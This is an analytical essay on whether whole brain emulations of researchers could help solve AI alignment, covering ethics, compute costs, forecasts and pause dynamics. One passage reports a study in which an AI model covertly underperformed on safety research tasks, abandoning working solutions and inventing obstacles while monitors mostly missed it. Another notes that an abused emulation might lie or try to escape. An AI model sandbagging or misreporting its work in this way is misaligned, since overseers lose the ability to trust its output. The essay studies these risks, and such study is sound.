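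Developers would have to decide how to treat emulations before anyone knew whether software can feel anything. *Can software suffer?* (2014) describes a paper by Anders Sandberg on the ethics of emulating human and animal brains. Sandberg proposes assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. An experiment on an emulated mouse would then need as much justification as one on a living mouse, and an experiment on an emulated person would need as much as one on a patient.

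Testing could create a large amount of experience. If testers tried a million versions of an emulation and talked to each for 200 minutes, the versions would live through a total of about 380 years. Most would be faulty, because the purpose of the tests is to find faults. Developers could reduce the total by testing single circuits instead of whole brains, comparing electrical activity instead of holding conversations, and keeping each run short. But slow errors in learning appear only after long runs, so finding them requires keeping a possibly damaged person running.

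Training a smaller, cheaper network to imitate the emulation wouldn't necessarily avoid this. The memo points out that developers might first have to run the emulation through years of experience to generate the training data.

Emulations would also depend completely on whoever ran them. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) argues that conscious emulations would probably be vulnerable and that other writers have paid too little attention to this. An operator could pause, copy, edit or delete an emulation, and outsiders might never know. Secrecy meant to protect an emulation project's discoveries would also prevent outsiders from checking how it treats its test subjects.

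### Who can consent?

Present scanning methods destroy the brain, so a living volunteer would have to agree to die, at least temporarily. Anyone who did so in the hope of surviving would be taking a large risk, because they may not survive if the copy isn't conscious. Jeffrey Brown, the MIT doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute, warns that careless work could lead people to give up their health or their agency for a digital model that isn't really "them". Scanning donors who have already died avoids killing anyone, but the project would have to wait for suitable people to die and preserve their brains before the tissue decays.

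A volunteer's consent to be scanned doesn't clearly cover the emulations made from their scan. A working emulation would remember agreeing, but nobody could have told the volunteer what it would be like to be one of hundreds of faulty versions. Subjects in medical research can normally withdraw, but if an emulation asked testers to stop, they could restore an earlier version that hadn't yet asked. A frozen emulation, which can't form new memories, wouldn't remember having refused. Testers could promise to stop whenever a copy asked, but damage might cause a copy to ask for no reason or prevent it from asking when it had a good reason.

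Making the copies safe also conflicts with treating them ethically. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that developers should avoid both creating unaligned AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. They think avoiding both would be extremely hard with systems that deserve such consideration. For example, to find out whether an emulated researcher is safe, developers might lock the emulation in, read its thoughts, deceive it about its situation, and edit its values if they didn't like the result. Each of these would seriously wrong an innocent person, even though it is a reasonable precaution with a machine.

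Bradley and Saad say the most obvious way to avoid mistreating such systems is not to create them, but they doubt that this is realistic and suggest other ways to reduce mistreatment. Not creating them isn't an option for a project whose purpose is to create human minds.

Using AI to build emulations conflicts with one reason for keeping human models out of AI, which is to avoid mind crime. Kumar and Garrabrant worried that an AI that models people might accidentally simulate someone who could suffer. An emulation project would try to create such a person deliberately, and would probably create many damaged ones first. It would at least know which of its programs might be people, so it could limit how long they run and let others inspect their treatment, whereas a mind that arose by accident inside an AI might go unnoticed. Developers who avoid human models mainly to keep their audits independent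 might accept that trade-off, but those who mainly want to avoid mind crime should probably use the AI for something else.

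## Could emulated researchers solve alignment?

Suppose a project gets past these dangers and produces a working emulation of an alignment researcher. Supporters of the plan expect the emulated researcher to have human values and years of expertise from the start. Operators could also make a hundred copies of one exceptional scientist, and might run them faster than a living brain.

How many copies of an emulated researcher could run, and how fast, depends on computing power. The 2026 memo that put the spillover from emulation research at about a day also estimates what emulations would cost to run. Its author, who posts as djbinder, is a biosecurity researcher with a doctorate in physics. Claude helped with the calculations, so the inputs need checking against the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which supplied many of them.

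### Why memory sets the cost

An emulation has to keep a record of every synapse, including which neurons it connects, how strong it is and what has happened to it recently. The memo allows 16 bytes for a synapse that can't learn and 32 bytes for one that can. For 170 trillion synapses, that comes to

170 × 10¹² × 32 = 5.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

or 5.4 petabytes. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes. The memo counts chips in units of Nvidia's H100, which has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the record would fill about 44,000 of them.

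The calculations themselves need far fewer chips. About 5,000 could do them if the program updated each synapse only when a signal arrived, working out in one step how its state had changed since the last signal. A simpler program that updated every synapse 10,000 times a second would need 400,000 to a million H100s, mainly because chips can't fetch the data fast enough. Nearly all of those updates would be unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second. But even with the more efficient program, idle synapses have to stay in memory, because a signal could reach any of them at any moment.

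Each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips, according to the memo, with 20,000 as the central estimate. Only an emulation at the top of that range would keep every synapse. To run one on 20,000 chips, developers would have to delete enough of the weakest synapses to fit the rest into about two petabytes. Nobody has tested what that would do to a detailed brain simulation, and some of the deleted synapses might hold part of what the person knows.

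The central figure of 20,000 chips is fairly optimistic, partly because it may assume too few synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and the estimate they consider most precise puts 164 trillion in the neocortex alone. With 1,000 trillion synapses, the central figure would rise to nearly 120,000 chips. It also assumes that five compartments are enough to represent a neuron's shape, though a faithful model might need hundreds.

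El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has just over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, about enough to hold one emulation that can learn, even without the memory savings.

### Why emulations would not think much faster than people

The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and every chip has to finish one step before any chip starts the next. To run an emulation *N* times as fast as a living brain, the computer must complete each step in

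100 / *N* microseconds.

With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds per time step to calculate their voltages. At five times real time, each step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for the synapses and for messages between chips. At ten times real time, a step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the voltage calculation. Adding chips would speed up that calculation but make each emulation more expensive. At 100 times real time, a step would last one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network.

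Even running an emulation at five times real time would be a big advance. Feng's whole-brain simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and its neurons were much simpler than real ones. Newer hardware should be faster, since Feng's team used chips with only 16 gigabytes of memory, but reaching five times real time would require a speedup of several hundred times.

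### The price of a virtual century

At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. If the emulation runs at five times real time, each hour of the emulated person's life costs $8,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior specialist's work. The real difference is probably larger, because an emulated person who can learn may need sleep, which helps the brain store memories, and the chips cost just as much during sleep. If the person works eight hours in every 24, each working hour costs $24,000.

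These figures make it possible to price Donald Hobson's virtual village, where emulated safety researchers work for a hundred years. A hundred residents would need two million chips, about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 by the forecast in the memo. They would cost $4 million an hour. At five times real time, their century would take 20 years, or about 175,000 hours:

$4 million × 175,000 = $700 billion.

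The same money would employ more than 85,000 living researchers for those 20 years at $400,000 a year each. Chips would get cheaper over that time, so the actual cost might be much lower, but it would have to fall a long way before emulation became a cheap source of labour.

Hobson imagined the century passing in five minutes, which requires a speed-up of about ten million. Each 0.1-millisecond step would then have to finish in about ten picoseconds, and light travels only three millimetres in that time. If all the parts had to stay synchronised, the computer could be no more than a few millimetres across.

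### Better hardware and smaller copies

Progress in AI chips will help emulations less than one might expect. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. They report that El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of a leading Japanese supercomputer of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

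Neuromorphic computers, whose circuits are modelled on neurons, compute only when a signal arrives and might suit emulations better. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest such systems, holds 128 billion synapses, so an emulation with 170 trillion synapses would need about 1,300 of them. Detailed neuron models are also hard to adapt to these computers because the voltages in the models change continuously.

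Developers could save much more through distillation, which means training a small network to imitate a large one. Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy gives a central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second as enough computing power for any mental task the brain can do. That is several hundred times less than the memo allows for an emulation. An H100 can reach about that speed on the calculations that neural networks use, so in the best case an emulated researcher might cost a few dollars an hour.

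But Carlsmith's figure is for performing the brain's tasks, not for preserving a particular person. A distilled copy could probably learn to give the same answers as the original over a few seconds. To learn how the original's opinions change over a year, it might need year-long examples. At five times real time, each example would take 73 days and cost $70 million to produce.

In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Lisa Thiergart objected to a similar idea, training a large network to predict neural activity. She worried that the network might match a brain's inputs and outputs while working differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in a new situation. A distilled researcher would have the same problem, so distilling an emulation to make it affordable would give developers less reason to trust it.

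### Researchers who cannot form memories

All these costs apply to emulations that can learn. The first emulations may well be frozen, or unable to learn, and Steven Byrnes doubts that frozen emulations could do research.

In the comments below *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Byrnes grants that people can do a lot without changing their synapses. For example, you can immediately answer questions about an upside-down purple tree, though you have probably never pictured one before. But in 2023 he thought GPT-4 could already do this about as well as a person. He thought people had the advantage in work that takes hours or weeks, where they form new ideas and build on them. A copy of the physicist Edward Witten with frozen synapses would know far more string theory than GPT-4, but Byrnes didn't think it could write groundbreaking papers as Witten does.

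Another participant proposed testing whether a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scanned while walking into the exam and emulated without plasticity, would still do well. Byrnes thought the emulation might, but said that the medallist had done much of the figuring out during months of practice beforehand. Alignment researchers need ideas that nobody has had yet, but an exam measures what somebody has already learnt to do. Language models have also reached the gold-medal standard since then, so passing this test would no longer distinguish an emulation from them.

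Dalrymple had no firm view. He said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also thought uploads that can't learn would be useless for reducing existential risk. Dalrymple's own hope rested on factored cognition, the division of hard thinking into smaller parts, which HCH also depends on. He was very unsure whether people can do this.

A frozen emulation could make up for lost memory by writing things down, as people with amnesia do. If it stays accurate for 30 seconds, the upper end of Benson-Tilsen's estimate, and spends half that time reading at 250 words a minute, each copy could take in about 60 words of notes. This would be enough for a small piece of arithmetic, but probably not for judging whether a long argument about AI safety has a flaw. A language model's weights don't normally change while it works either, but it can take in a whole book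 of notes at once.

A tree of frozen copies would also be expensive. If each copy consults ten others and there are six levels below the top, the tree contains 1,111,111 copies. If each thinks for 30 seconds, together they would do about 9,300 hours of thinking, less than five years of one person's work, for about $74 million. If factored cognition works well, that might be a fair price for an answer nobody could get any other way. But developers could first test the method on language models, at far lower cost, before anyone scans a brain.

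### Would a century of research be enough?

Emulations that can learn would avoid Byrnes's objection, but people disagree about what they would achieve. In the comments on the same discussion, one person thought that a community of ordinary alignment researchers could solve the problem in a hundred years if it has a solution. Another expected them to choose a plausible-sounding solution that doesn't work and kill everyone at the end of the hundred years.

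The disagreement is about whether researchers can tell a real solution from a false one. Extra time helps a great deal when mistakes show up quickly, but much less if they become visible only when a superhuman AI acts on them.

Copying one person makes this problem worse. Suppose that a proposal has a fatal flaw and that any one reviewer has a 30% chance of missing it. If ten reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten miss it is

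0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006%.

Ten copies of the same reviewer will tend to miss the same things, so the chance could stay close to 30%. The copies would become less alike as they had different experiences, but they would start with the same education and blind spots. A project would therefore do better to scan several researchers who disagree than to copy one researcher a hundred times.

Speed also helps less if the work includes experiments. If a living researcher spends half their time waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up, thinking five times as fast cuts a ten-year project to six years rather than two. Running the emulated researchers would also use chips that they need for most experiments on AI.

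The commenter who expected failure hoped that emulated researchers could be upgraded as well as sped up. In this more ambitious plan, emulated people could in principle edit their own brains to become more intelligent. But even small chemical changes can alter a person's character, and a large increase in intelligence would be a far bigger change. The memo's author suspects that the effects would be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI whose design people control. If emulated researchers can't solve alignment without upgrades, the plan needs upgraded researchers, but each upgrade weakens the original reason for trusting them, which was that they were copies of people.

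### How far to trust an emulated person

Emulated researchers would have the advantage of starting with human values only if the copying preserved those values. Medical evidence suggests that some copying errors would matter more than others. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, so fast signalling seems fairly robust. Learning is more delicate. Sedatives called benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories, and changing one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore sound normal in its first interview but change over the following months.

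A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* was more optimistic, because people know roughly how human minds go wrong and can often recognise the signs. This is an advantage over an unfamiliar kind of AI, but only if the emulation fails in human ways. The same participant distinguished human-like systems from "humanish" ones, which look similar but work differently, and thought that experiments could show which kind a project had made.

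The missing body could also change a person. Hormones and other chemicals from the body affect mood and drives, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much of this chemistry an emulation needs. Some people think it would have to reproduce the original body's chemistry to keep the person's temperament. Others point out that people can lose limbs, organs or senses and remain themselves. A simple virtual body might be enough to preserve identity, but somebody who lived in one for decades, away from family and perhaps with only copies of themselves to talk to, might still lose their sound judgment.

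Even a perfect copy of a researcher might not deserve the trust that people placed in the original. In an ordinary job, a researcher is constrained by colleagues, laws and limited influence. An emulated researcher might be able to copy themselves and might be designing the most powerful technology in the world. Nobody has been in that position, so a good record in ordinary life is only modest evidence of how they would use that power.

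The scanned volunteers may not be typical either. One commenter warned that anyone willing to die for an uncertain copy could be a dangerous fanatic. Others replied that explorers and mountaineers have accepted terrible risks without being fanatics, and that people who were already dying might volunteer. These replies make volunteers easier to imagine, but the volunteers must also be excellent alignment researchers, and there are few of those.

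The people running the emulations need watching too. Suppose that an honest researcher has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe design when somebody presents it in a particular way. An operator who restores the same saved copy and tries 100 different presentations has a

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

chance of getting at least one approval, if the attempts are independent. The operator could publish that one and delete the rest. An emulated expert's endorsement is therefore worth little unless outsiders can see every run.

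The same control makes abuse easy. A commenter mentioned MMAcevedo, a character in a short story whose brain scan other people copy and put to work for years after his death. A real emulation in that position would have good reasons to lie to its operators, do poor work or try to escape. Emulated researchers would be owed decent treatment, and it would also help make them trustworthy. At the least, they would need rest, company, a way to refuse work, and outside inspectors the operator can't dismiss.

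In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon presented joint work with Carl Shulman that treats emulation as a possible aid to building safe AI, but not as a stable end state. On that view, emulated researchers would have to build safe AI before competition or self-modification changed them and the world around them.

### Having AI do the research instead

The main alternative is to have AI systems work on alignment directly. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model, if each copy uses 8 to 16 chips. Even if each copy needed 100 chips, they could run 200. In the memo's comparison, a language model drafts a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulated person takes several hours at $40,000 an hour, which makes the document about a million times as expensive. An emulation would be worth that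 cost only for work that requires a human, or a particular human.

The memo also expresses doubt that emulations would be easier to trust. Developers put much more effort into training, testing and inspecting language models than anyone has put into checking emulated minds. Researchers could inspect every number in an emulation, but nobody knows how to read a person's intentions from trillions of synapses.

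But AIs that do research can be hard to trust too. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when the work was presented as capabilities research. The company's monitors mostly missed this, and its researchers did not find the exact cause.

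This is close to the worst kind of failure for a plan in which AI solves alignment, because the people relying on the work may not notice that it is poor. The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors, so it doesn't prove that the model was trying to stop safety research in general. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

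The result strengthens the case for having researchers whose minds work differently from the AI's, but it doesn't show that they should be emulations. An emulated person could also do poor work on purpose, and might have better reasons to than an AI would. Living researchers can check an AI's work for a small fraction of the price. An emulation would add most when only one or two people have the necessary judgment and they are already fully occupied, because hiring more staff can't produce a second copy of an exceptional scientist.

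### An emulation as a specimen of human values

A more modest proposal is to study an emulation instead of employing it. Developers could ask it questions to learn what people value, then use the answers to guide the design of AI. Cost would matter much less. At $8,000 an hour, asking one emulated person 1,000 moral questions, with an hour to think about each, would cost about $8 million.

An emulation would allow experiments that nobody can do on a living person. Researchers could ask a question, restore the emulation from a copy saved beforehand, and ask again in different words, so that memory of the first attempt couldn't affect the second. They could also alter one circuit and see which judgments changed. If they treated the emulation as a person, they would need its consent for this.

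According to the memo, the benefit would be small, at least while advanced AI is still being developed. Language models have learnt a great deal about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people, whereas the scan needed for an emulation kills the person. One emulation also represents only one person, so a fair sample would require many such scans. The most interesting question is what people would want after years of reflection, but answering it requires an emulation that stays faithful to the person for years, which is the hardest kind to build and check.

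Research on the brain might help with alignment before anyone completes an emulation. Neuroscientists could learn how the brain forms values and assigns rewards. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that fast links between brains and computers could also help, and that they might be possible long before digital people.

Using an emulated person as a specimen would also bring back the problem that Kumar and Garrabrant began with. If developers train an AI to satisfy that person, the AI will learn what the person approves of, including what they overlook. People could study the emulation themselves and keep the AI away from it, but they would then have to explain their findings to the AI. Alignment researchers turned to human models because it is hard to write down what people want, and this approach would face the same difficulty.

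## Could emulation arrive in time?

The plan could work on either of two schedules. Emulation could arrive before dangerous AI, and the emulated researchers could then solve alignment. Or very capable AI could arrive first and build the emulations, while people held off on building anything more dangerous until the emulated researchers had solved alignment. Under current forecasts, the first is very unlikely. The second depends on how fast tissue can be studied and how long a pause in AI development would last.

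### When forecasters expect a human emulation

Schons thinks scientists could build an accurate emulation of a small brain, such as a fly's, within three to eight years. If they succeed, Schons's optimistic forecast is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, arriving between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

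This forecast is for a generic human brain that combines data from many people. Copying a particular alignment researcher is harder, and Schons gives no date for it.

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) is more cautious. It estimates that expansion microscopy might make a human connectome possible in about 25 to 50 years (2049 to 2074), and calls even that highly uncertain. Its earliest date for the wiring diagram alone is slightly later than Schons's date for a working emulation.

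Forecasts for the mouse connectome are closer together. In a 2021 Simons Foundation article, John Ngai, who leads the BRAIN Initiative at the US National Institutes of Health, expected the technology to need at least five more years before scientists could start making the map. Wellcome's 2023 report *Scaling up connectomics*, the source of many of the cost estimates, recommends a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. Payne is the most optimistic, predicting one at the end of 2029.

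When Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, human emulation was largely theoretical. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that neuroscientists can now collect data from living neurons about a hundred times faster than they could then, which means the rate has doubled roughly every two and a half years. That is fast for a laboratory science, but no method yet records every neuron's pulses in any animal, even a worm.

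AI has already greatly reduced the expected cost of proofreading, but Schons doubts that it will do the same for the rest of emulation. Emulation involves dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones, and many of them involve handling tissue, where chemistry limits the speed. Much of the skill comes from years of lab work, and the equipment is expensive. New findings could also add work. For example, if an accurate neuron model needed hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few, the scan would take far longer, however good the software was.

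### When forecasters expect AGI

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

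To get from 27 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes

log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2 doublings,

or about 22 months at the present rate, which would be autumn 2028. If each doubling took twice as long, the date would be summer 2030. Neither is a forecast of AGI, because AI may be much better at tasks with checkable answers than at the rest of what people do.

AI is also starting to speed up its own development. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes METR's assessment, based on an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own AI. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure properly because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version.

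Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again. Zvi Mowshowitz takes the METR assessment to mean that full RSI may be less than a year away if the trend continues, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that another year or two of the present trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

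Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks suggest, because real work is messier. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

This is a good reason to distrust dates like 2027, but it makes emulation only slightly more likely to come first. If Naam is right and AGI takes ten years, it will still arrive more than a decade before Schons's date for a human emulation. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and finds essentially no overlap between AGI and emulation forecasts. Emulation could probably come first only if AI progress stalled for decades or somebody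 stopped it.

### How many microscopes a human brain needs

AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so perhaps a government or company could buy a faster scan. The size of the job is easiest to understand in microscope-years, the work one microscope does running for a year.

For electron microscopy, the memo starts with 20 machines scanning a mouse brain in about four years, which is 80 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so it would take

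80 × 2,400 = 192,000 microscope-years.

Nobody has scanned the mouse brain yet, although the memo's wording suggests that somebody has. The figure of 80 probably comes from Wellcome's projection that a mouse brain would take 20 microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain would take 240,000. Collins and colleagues separately estimated 140 microscope-years for a mouse and 333,000 for a human, based on the projected speed of the fastest electron microscopes.

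Expansion microscopy is currently slower. At the speed Tavakoli's team reported for LICONN, imaging a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. According to the memo, a newer light-sheet microscope called ExA-SPIM, which lights up a whole plane of tissue at once, records voxels 56 times as fast. Dividing 900,000 by 56 gives about 16,000 microscope-years.

| Method | Mouse (microscope-years) | Human (microscope-years) |
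|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, the memo's figure | 80 | 192,000 |
| Electron microscopy, Wellcome's projection | 100 | 240,000 |
| Electron microscopy, Collins and colleagues | 140 | 333,000 |
| Expansion, at LICONN's reported speed | nearly 400 | 900,000 |
| Expansion, with optics as fast as ExA-SPIM's | about 7 | 16,000 |
| Expansion, best combination in Collins and colleagues | 4.7 | 11,400 |

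The two lowest estimates are for equipment that nobody has put together. ExA-SPIM is fast partly because it uses large voxels. Even if the tissue were expanded to 24 times its original size in each direction, each voxel would cover about 42 × 42 × 104 nanometres of the original brain, according to Collins and colleagues. They assume that tracing neurons requires voxels smaller than about 13 × 13 × 46 nanometres, so they leave ExA-SPIM out of their comparison. The figure of 16,000 assumes a microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's resolution.

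Their own best combination uses a different light-sheet microscope, which images the top layer of a gel, dissolves that layer with ultraviolet light and moves on to the next. Its developers imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb this way in ten days. They expanded the tissue only twofold, which was enough to follow axons but not some dendrites and synapses. The estimate of 11,400 assumes the method works equally well at 4.5-fold expansion. Collins and colleagues also point out that a whole expanded brain is too large for these microscopes, and that nobody has a reliable way to cut one up without losing tissue at the cuts.

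Dalrymple's 2023 plan assumed a much slower microscope and would take about six million microscope-years, over 500 times the lowest estimate in the table. Any estimate of the microscope time for a human scan therefore still depends mostly on a guess about which microscope will exist.

If the memo's estimate is right, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year, or 64,000 could do it in three months. Manufacturers now make a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind a year. At $200,000 each, 64,000 would cost about $13 billion, which is small compared with spending on AI. But if the emulation needed four separate rounds of antibody staining, it would need four times the imaging. Electron microscopes could not meet the three-month schedule, because even the memo's lower estimate implies that more than 750,000 would be needed.

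The chemistry would be a big job but a manageable one. In the memo's plan, workers or robots cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block needs about an hour and a half of handling, or roughly 900 person-years in all. (One of the memo's appendices says the swollen blocks measure 16 centimetres on a side and would fill 10 to 20 rooms. A one-millimetre block swollen sixteenfold measures 16 millimetres, so they would take up about a thousandth of that volume.)

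### How long emulation takes once AGI exists

If AGI arrived tomorrow, software could take over tracing, proofreading and experimental design. The memo divides the remaining work into stages that mostly have to happen in order.

| Stage | Months | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the functional model | 3–12 | Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 | Every correction means scanning another brain |
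| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks |
| Total | 7–20 | |

The author thinks about six months might just be possible if almost everything worked first time, but considers more than a year realistic.

Finding the functional model takes longest because of plasticity. To find its rules, laboratories would grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a chosen way, fix them chemically at a chosen moment and measure the molecules inside. Fixing a neuron kills it, so each neuron can be measured at only one moment. A million measurements might cost $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion, and nobody knows how many are needed. Even the optimistic schedule includes one batch of neurons to find the rules and another to check them.

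An AI could instead simulate the molecules in a synapse. One recent simulation took about 2,400 hours of processor time to model ten seconds of activity in a single dendritic spine, and it included only one of the chemical pathways involved. The memo estimates that simulation costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as a laboratory experiment. Better algorithms could close much of that gap, but someone would still have to grow at least one batch of real neurons to check whether the simulated rules were right.

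A short calculation shows why faster thinking doesn't remove the delay. Let *P* be the months the project spends waiting for tissue and *C* the months it spends on analysis and design. If AI does the analysis and design *s* times as fast, the project takes

*T = P + C / s*.

Suppose *P* and *C* are both 12 months. The project takes 13.2 months with *s* = 10 and just over 12 with *s* = 1,000, so making the AI another hundred times faster saves about five weeks. More microscopes and robots would shorten some of *P*, but not the time neurons take to mature.

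The memo's schedule also leaves out a long trial to catch slow errors in the finished emulation's learning. Even at five times the speed of a living brain, watching an emulated researcher through five years of life would take another year. Ten years of research by emulated researchers would take another two, even if they never had to wait for an experiment. A pause would be of little use if it ended when the first emulation began running, so three years is a more realistic minimum than one.

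### The cost of going without human models

These estimates start from the arrival of AGI of any kind. An AI with few or no human models would probably arrive later than an ordinary one, since it couldn't learn to reason from human writing. Nobody has estimated the delay. If it were two years, ordinary models would have time for

24 / 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings

of METR's time horizon at the present rate, roughly a hundredfold increase.

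No developer has a two-year lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that gave up training on human text to build a safer AI scientist would fall behind its competitors long before that AI had designed a microscope. The company could use ordinary models to catch up, but it would then be relying on the kind of AI the plan was meant to avoid.

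The delay matters much less if everyone else has paused AI development. A plan that uses AI without human models therefore depends even more on a pause than one that uses ordinary AI.

### Would a pause last long enough?

Suppose governments agree to stop developing more powerful AI, and that the agreement has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month. Divide the *T* months that emulation needs into *n* short intervals. The pause survives each interval with a probability of about 1 − *hT/n*, so it survives all of them with probability

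(1 − *hT/n*)ⁿ,

which approaches *e*^(−*hT*) as the intervals get shorter.

If *h* is 5%, a pause has a 55% chance of lasting a year. If *h* is 10%, the chance is 30%. The table also covers pauses of three years, the time needed for emulation and two years of research, and five years, the time needed if AI without human models took two years longer to build.

| How long the pause must last | *h* = 2% | *h* = 5% | *h* = 10% |
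|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 79% | 55% | 30% |
| 3 years | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 5 years | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |

Assuming a constant risk is a simplification. A pause might become more secure as inspectors gained experience and governments got used to it, or weaker as computing got cheaper and more groups became able to break the agreement in secret. Either way, the extra two years reduce the chance of success most when the pause is fragile. The reduction is about two fifths at a monthly risk of 2%, and more than nine tenths at 10%.

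Current proposals are for a far shorter waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would make companies wait before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) gives the length as 60 to 90 days. Even 90 days is less than half the seven months in the fastest version of the memo's schedule.

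The waiting period is meant instead to give people time to test each new model and improve security. It wouldn't stop companies from building the next model with older tools. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the waiting period. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted its own wait, but only for 14 days.

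Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, however, have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban could give emulation decades to arrive if Congress passed it and other countries passed similar laws.

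A ban might also block the emulation work it was meant to allow time for. An AI able to invent scanners and work out how synapses change during learning would be very powerful even if it knew nothing about people, so the law would need an exemption for it. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the AI contained no models of humans, which nobody can yet do. Without the exemption, scientists would have only the AI that existed when the ban began. With today's AI and a lot more money, they might achieve emulation some years before Schons's dates, but the ban would probably still have to last for decades.

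### Should anyone fund the work now?

One argument for early funding is that the field is so small that a single good scientist or a modest grant can make a noticeable difference. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and at most about 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Schons thinks that roughly $100 million could pay for an organised effort to emulate an insect or a young fish, which would show what data is needed to emulate a larger brain. Zanichelli's team want reliable long-term funding for specialised companies and non-profits, because ordinary academic laboratories are poorly suited to building large scanning operations.

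Accurate brain models could also let researchers test treatments for mental illness on a computer before trying them on animals or patients. Schons took up the subject mainly because of the dangers of AI. Given how fast AI is advancing, Schons is now less sure that emulation will help with those dangers, but still thinks it is worth doing for science and medicine.

The memo considers only how the investment would affect the risk from AI, and concludes that it is probably not worth making. It argues that AGI could soon learn for itself most of what scientists learn before it arrives. All the emulation research done worldwide before AGI might bring emulation forward by only half a month if AGI is three years away, or three months if it is twenty years away. An extra $100 million would account for about nine days of that.

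Those nine days matter only if a pause would otherwise have collapsed during them. If the pause has to last *T* months and the investment saves *Δ* months, the probability of that is about

*h × Δ × e*^(−*hT*).

It is highest when *h* = 1/*T*. With *T* = 12 and *Δ* = 0.3, the maximum is 0.9%, and the author uses 0.3% because the real risk of collapse is unlikely to be exactly the one that makes early work most valuable. The author then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, a 10% chance that a pause is politically possible if so, and a cut of ten percentage points in the risk of existential catastrophe if the emulations arrive in time:

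0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.000003.

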